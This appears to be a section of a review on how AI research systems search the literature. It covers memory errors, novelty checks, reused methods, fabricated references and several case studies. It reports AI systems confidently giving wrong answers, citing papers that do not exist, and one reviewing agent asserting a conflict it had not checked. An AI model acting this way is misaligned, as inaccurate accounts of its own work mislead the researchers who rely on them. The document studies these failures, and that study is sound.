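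A model's memory is still least reliable in the cases that matter most for research. The model knows nothing newer than its training data, and it struggles when later work has revised an earlier finding. For three of the materials, researchers have since replaced an older account of the magnetic order. Sun and Peng scored how well each condition preferred the current account. Memory averaged 0.33, one search 0.69 and the full agent 0.64, though three materials are too few for dependable averages.

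Performance from memory also varied widely between materials. Claude Sonnet 5's correctness from memory ranged from 0 on some to 1 on others, while the full agent stayed above two-thirds on all of them. An average can hide this variation, which matters because a research project usually depends on one particular material.

The model also gave little warning when it was wrong. Of the 49 answers from memory that earned no credit for correctness, only six declined to name an order, and the other 43 gave a wrong order with some confidence. For two iron compounds, the model named the right kind of order every time but gave the wrong propagation vector, with confidence between 55 and 90. GPT-4.1 was also overconfident about its novel theories. It gave those written from memory a 67% chance of being true on average, but later papers supported only 34% of the predictions they tested. The two figures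 cover different sets of laws because most of the novel ones had never been tested.

Asking the model for sources is only a partial safeguard. Sun and Peng looked up the titles Claude Sonnet 5 cited from memory. For a quarter of the orders whose citations they could look up, none of the titles led to a real paper. When a cited paper existed and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time, compared with 7% for the full agent.

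These errors are a problem for having a system search only when it is unsure. If Claude Sonnet 5 had skipped the search whenever its confidence was at least 80, about a third of the orders it accepted from memory would have been wrong. A better rule might also depend on how the answer will be used. A system could rely on memory for a background detail but look up any fact that decides which experiment it runs.

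## Cases where research systems found or missed earlier work

An ablation measures the average effect of searching but shows little about how a particular search goes wrong. Audits and case reports can show this, but people tend to write up cases that were embarrassing or impressive, so it matters who chose each case and why.

### Known ideas labelled as new

The AI Scientist's novelty check, which searches Semantic Scholar, did badly in an early independent test. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the system work on recommender systems that use less energy and gave it two seed ideas, neither of them really new. The system, running on GPT-4o, added ten ideas of its own and labelled all 12 as novel.

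One system labeled several well-known techniques as novel, including micro-batching, which means training a model on very small groups of examples at a time. One of its seed ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a way of estimating how well a model performs with less computation. The system called this idea novel too, although Semantic Scholar already held papers that used exactly that name, and then wrote a manuscript about it without citing any of them.

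Beel and colleagues blame a reliance on keyword matching, but that doesn't explain the e-fold case very well, because keyword search works best on exact names. It seems more likely that the model never searched for the name, or that it retrieved the papers and misjudged them.

The test covered only one subject, and the system had rejected a few ideas in earlier trials, so 12 out of 12 is not a reliable error rate. Some of the techniques may also have been new to recommender systems, in which case "novel" was wrong only because they were already known in other fields.

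### Borrowed methods without credit

An idea is much harder to trace once a system has reworded it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 researchers in language processing to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. Other teams had published 14 of these as showcase examples: ten papers by The AI Scientist and four proposals from a study led by Chenglei Si. The other 36 were new proposals from Si's generator, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of 12 topics, an expert chose three of five proposals to examine.

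The experts were told to presume plagiarism and search for the original. They scored each document from 1 to 5. A 5 meant that the whole method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and a 4 meant that much of it combined two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the people who wrote the papers the experts had named.

Gupta and Pruthi contacted the original authors, who confirmed a plagiarism score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%) and lowered six other scores to 2 or 3. In another six cases, the original authors could not be reached. If they had confirmed scores at the same rate, the total would be about 16 documents (32%). Telling people to presume plagiarism probably encourages them to find it, and authors may be quick to recognise their own work in somebody else's. The confirmed cases are still hard to dismiss, because anyone can compare the two texts.

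One of Si's showcased proposals used a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is. A 2023 paper had already described the same object under its ordinary name, a weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly each pair of items is connected), and the rest of the method matched too. The reviewers in Si's study were also experts, but they were rating novelty and feasibility, and none of them noticed the overlap. Searching for "resonance graph" would not have helped, because the searcher had to work out what the invented term meant and then look for it under the field's own name. This is close to the skill Burgess and colleagues had in mind.

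The model can reproduce a method from its training data without a record of where the method came from, so any disguise may have been unintentional.

Gupta and Pruthi investigated why automated checks miss such cases. They had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers, then measured how often two models detected the copying.

| What the model had to work with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
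| The copy and the original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a Semantic Scholar search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The copy and its own memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Both models were good at recognising a copy when given the original, so most of the failures came from not finding the original. OpenScholar and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them, although OpenScholar was not designed to detect copies. The models are from 2024, and current ones would probably write better queries. A larger problem is that the test set contained only copies, so a check that rejected every proposal would have scored 100%.

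### Rejecting ideas that were new

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing novelty checks for both kinds of error. They took 95 machine-learning papers published after the judging model's training ended and rewrote every one as four research proposals, each more heavily disguised than the last. Each check received a proposal and a fixed pool of up to 20 papers.

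The check should reject the proposal if the original paper is in the pool and accept it if the researchers remove that paper, because nothing left in the pool describes the same work. A good check should also accept the 400 AI-generated ideas Liu and colleagues used, which later papers had at least partly carried out. The table shows four of the seven checks and ClaimNov, which Liu and colleagues built.

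| Check | Copies rejected with original in pool, out of 380 | Copies rejected with original removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, first version | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| The AI Scientist, second version | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Si's generator | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The AI Scientist's check approved everything in Beel and colleagues' test but rejected half of the good ideas in Liu and colleagues' test. The difference is even larger for Si's check. According to Gupta and Pruthi, it discards only about 1% of proposals in normal use, but in Liu and colleagues' test it rejected 96% of ideas that researchers went on to pursue. That test used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the judge and gave each check a pool of closely related papers instead of an open search. A check's error rate therefore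 seems to depend heavily on the model and search it uses, and can't be treated as a fixed property of its design.

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into one to four claims about its problem, method, resources or results. It compares each claim with similar ones from earlier papers, then gives a model the whole comparison for a verdict. Its results are not significantly different from CoI-Agent's once the analysis accounts for several proposals coming from the same paper. The same model wrote and judged the proposals, which may have affected all the scores.

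When the original was removed from the pool, which has the same effect as a search that fails to find it, ClaimNov accepted 362 of the 380 copies as novel. These answers were correct for the pool it had, but in real use each would have been a copied paper labeled "novel", and a more accurate judge could not have corrected this without the original.

A system can correctly judge an idea new and still miss the earlier work it borrows from. Liu and colleagues inserted one known contribution into each of 100 new ideas. ClaimNov correctly judged 91 of the ideas new, but ranked the source of the inserted contribution first for only 25. A BM25 search using the full text of the proposal ranked the source first for 74. A system could use ClaimNov's claim-by-claim comparison to judge novelty and BM25 to find the work to cite.

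### References that do not exist or do not fit

Fabricated references are easier to count than borrowed ideas, though the counts vary widely with the method. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) ran an automated check on all 253 complete submissions and found at least one suspicious reference in 56% of them. The check flagged any reference that a web search couldn't match, so some of the flagged references were probably real.

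*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) is a corrected audit of the references in 50 surveys about language models. Its first version reported that 17% of the references were fabricated. The corrected version, based on the surveys' source files, puts the share at about 0.14%. Most of the apparent fabrications came from how the first audit had extracted and classified the references.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful audit for comparing designs. Five AI Scientist systems, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote 15 papers on the same five computer-systems problems. Software looked up every reference in several databases, and people then checked the ones it flagged.

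| System | Where its references come from | References that did not exist |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | Model's memory | 42 of 201 (20.9%) |
| AI-Researcher | Model's memory | 21 of 222 (9.5%) |
| AutoResearchClaw | Several search services, plus a fixed list | 3 of 196 (1.5%) |
| The AI Scientist, second version | Search results | 0 of 159 |
| ScientistOne | Search results | 0 of 337 |

All the systems used the same underlying model, so the differences must come from how they use it. AutoResearchClaw's three failures were the same entry repeated in three papers, a real paper that someone had typed into the system's fixed list under an informal title. So the systems that took their references from searches invented essentially none. Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne and had to adapt the other four systems to these tasks, but this could hardly explain 42 nonexistent papers.

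A paper can be unreliable even if all its references are real. The AI Scientist had no fabricated references, but Meng and colleagues could reproduce the reported result in only 5 of the 12 papers where they tried. A real reference can also be irrelevant, and checking only that the cited paper exists won't catch this. *BizSage* (2026), which introduces a system for business research, reports an audit of competing systems in which one, InternAgent-1.5, had only five fabricated references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields.

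Invented references are also entering the literature that these systems search. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers of all kinds, mostly by human authors. Ordinary mistakes also leave some references that match no known title, so the researchers measured how far the rate of unmatched references had risen above its level before chatbots became common. They estimate, from data up to August 2025, that four large collections gained about 147,000 invented references that year.

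The rates are still low, from 0.2% of references on the biology preprint server bioRxiv to 1.9% on the social-science server SSRN. But journals rarely catch the errors. When Zhao and colleagues followed bioRxiv preprints to publication, 85% of the unmatched references remained. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that a study of biomedical papers in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in 1 of every 2,828 papers in 2023 and 1 of every 277 in early 2026. A system that follows citations should therefore confirm that a paper exists before repeating what others have written about it.

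### Open problems with published solutions

Searching has also shown that some supposedly unsolved problems had been solved long ago. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records their status. "Open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. He withdrew the post after Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about.

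In Google DeepMind's 2026 case study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, the team ran its system on 700 problems marked as open, used a model to filter the answers and had mathematicians judge those that remained. The system resolved 13 problems. Eight of them already had solutions in the literature. For the other five, the system produced its own solutions, which seemed to be new.

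This is better evidence than a single anecdote because the team started from a long list and reported the total. It does not measure recall, since nobody knows how many of the other 687 problems also have a forgotten solution. The team also warns of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data and people mistake it for a new one, so the five solutions are only "seemingly" new.

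Finding an old solution is a real contribution, and machines are well suited to it because the solution may be in a decades-old paper that uses different notation and proves the result only as a step towards something else. Checking a match is also unusually clear-cut in mathematics because a mathematician can read the old proof and confirm that it settles the problem.

### A competing paper found by Agon

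Agon is an AI Scientist system that people have used in more than ten fields. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the "101st-paper trap", in which a researcher or agent who has read 100 papers in a field may naturally arrive at an idea that the 101st already contains. To avoid this, Agon searches, reads selected papers in full, writes a note on each, and uses the papers' references and vocabulary for the next round of searches.

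In May 2026, Agon was working on a router, a small program that picks the best of several robot-control models for each task. Its first literature run took less than two hours. Agon found 55 candidate papers in the first round and read four in full. In the second round, it found 26 more and read two. The run ended after the third round turned up only one new paper.

The search results included RoboRouter, an earlier paper on the same kind of routing that had been withdrawn from a conference because of incorrect references, and GPC, a method that could combine only models of the same design. GPC's limitation left room for a router that chooses between models of different designs, which became the project's direction.

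According to the report, manual review had completely missed RoboRouter. But the manual review it documents covered about 240 papers for an earlier project on a different question, so it was less likely to find a paper on routing. Agon also wrote this part of the report, which Sun and colleagues included as a showcase. The case shows a search changing the direction of a project, but it doesn't show that Agon searches better than people do.

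Sun and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. One of Agon's reviewing agents read only the abstract of a paper and wrongly claimed that the paper conflicted with a proposed idea. The agent revising the idea accepted the criticism without checking it. After several rounds of this, the idea had become a safe and uninteresting benchmark.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like system

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The enzyme system's function was still unknown in early October. The case drew attention because of the dispute that followed, so it doesn't show how often such disputes arise.

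Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's "Claude-led" CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, CNN, October).

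Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them, *The New York Times* reported in September in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. If both accounts are accurate, two groups may have reached the same result independently. Records of the instructions people gave the agents could help determine how much people guided the search.

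No literature search could have revealed the overlap, because the Copenhagen work was unpublished. An AI Scientist can report that it found no published match, but it cannot rule out that someone else has an unpublished result.

### What a novelty report can claim

No number of unsuccessful searches can prove that an idea is new. They can only make it more likely. Suppose a share $q$ of a system's ideas already exist in print, and its check recognises a share $r$ of those. If the check never rejects a new idea, the chance that an idea it passes is already in print is

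$$P(\text{in print} \mid \text{no match}) = \frac{q(1-r)}{q(1-r) + (1-q)}$$

If a quarter of the ideas are already in print and the check catches 60% of those, an idea that passes still has about a 12% chance of being in print. If the check catches 95%, the chance falls to 1.6%. So "no match found" means very little unless the reader has some idea of $r$, the share of already published ideas that the check catches. That share will be lower when the earlier work uses unfamiliar terms or is in an index the system didn't search.

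Agon stopped searching when another round found almost nothing new. This is a sensible stopping rule, but it shows only that one line of searching was no longer finding new papers. Agon would still miss a group of papers that use different terms and share no citations with the first group.

A single novelty score hides most of this. ClaimNov, for example, rates how fully each matched paper covers a claim, from 0 to 1, and combines the ratings $e_1, e_2, \dots$, with the highest first:

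$$a = \frac{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1}\, e_i}{\sum_i 0.5^{\,i-1}}$$

If one paper covers the claim completely ($e_1 = 1$) and nine others share only its topic ($e_i = 0.25$), the coverage is 0.63 and the novelty score, $1 - a$, is 0.37. The claim then looks partly new even though one paper already covers all of it. ClaimNov's final verdict avoids this problem because the judging model also receives the individual matches, and a human reader should see them too.

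*ScholarStack* (2026) is a system for storing what agents learn from papers. Each summary of several papers must include a list of the studies considered, the conditions under which the summary applies, and a label for each piece of evidence as supporting, opposing or limiting the conclusion. Its developers designed these requirements for literature summaries, but a novelty report needs similar statements of its limits.

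Such a report should start with the exact claim being checked, since a technique can be old in general but new in one field. It should list every query, the databases and filters used, the date of each search and the latest papers in the index. It should also say whether the search included withdrawn papers and preprints, because a search of only accepted papers would have missed RoboRouter. For each of the closest papers, it should explain how the paper differs from the claim and say whether the system read the full text or only the abstract. These details might have exposed Agon's imaginary conflict.

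An accurate entry for the e-fold idea might have read: "No match in Semantic Scholar on 3 February; four queries, titles and abstracts only; the term 'e-fold' not searched." A reader could then have noticed the missing search and quickly run it.
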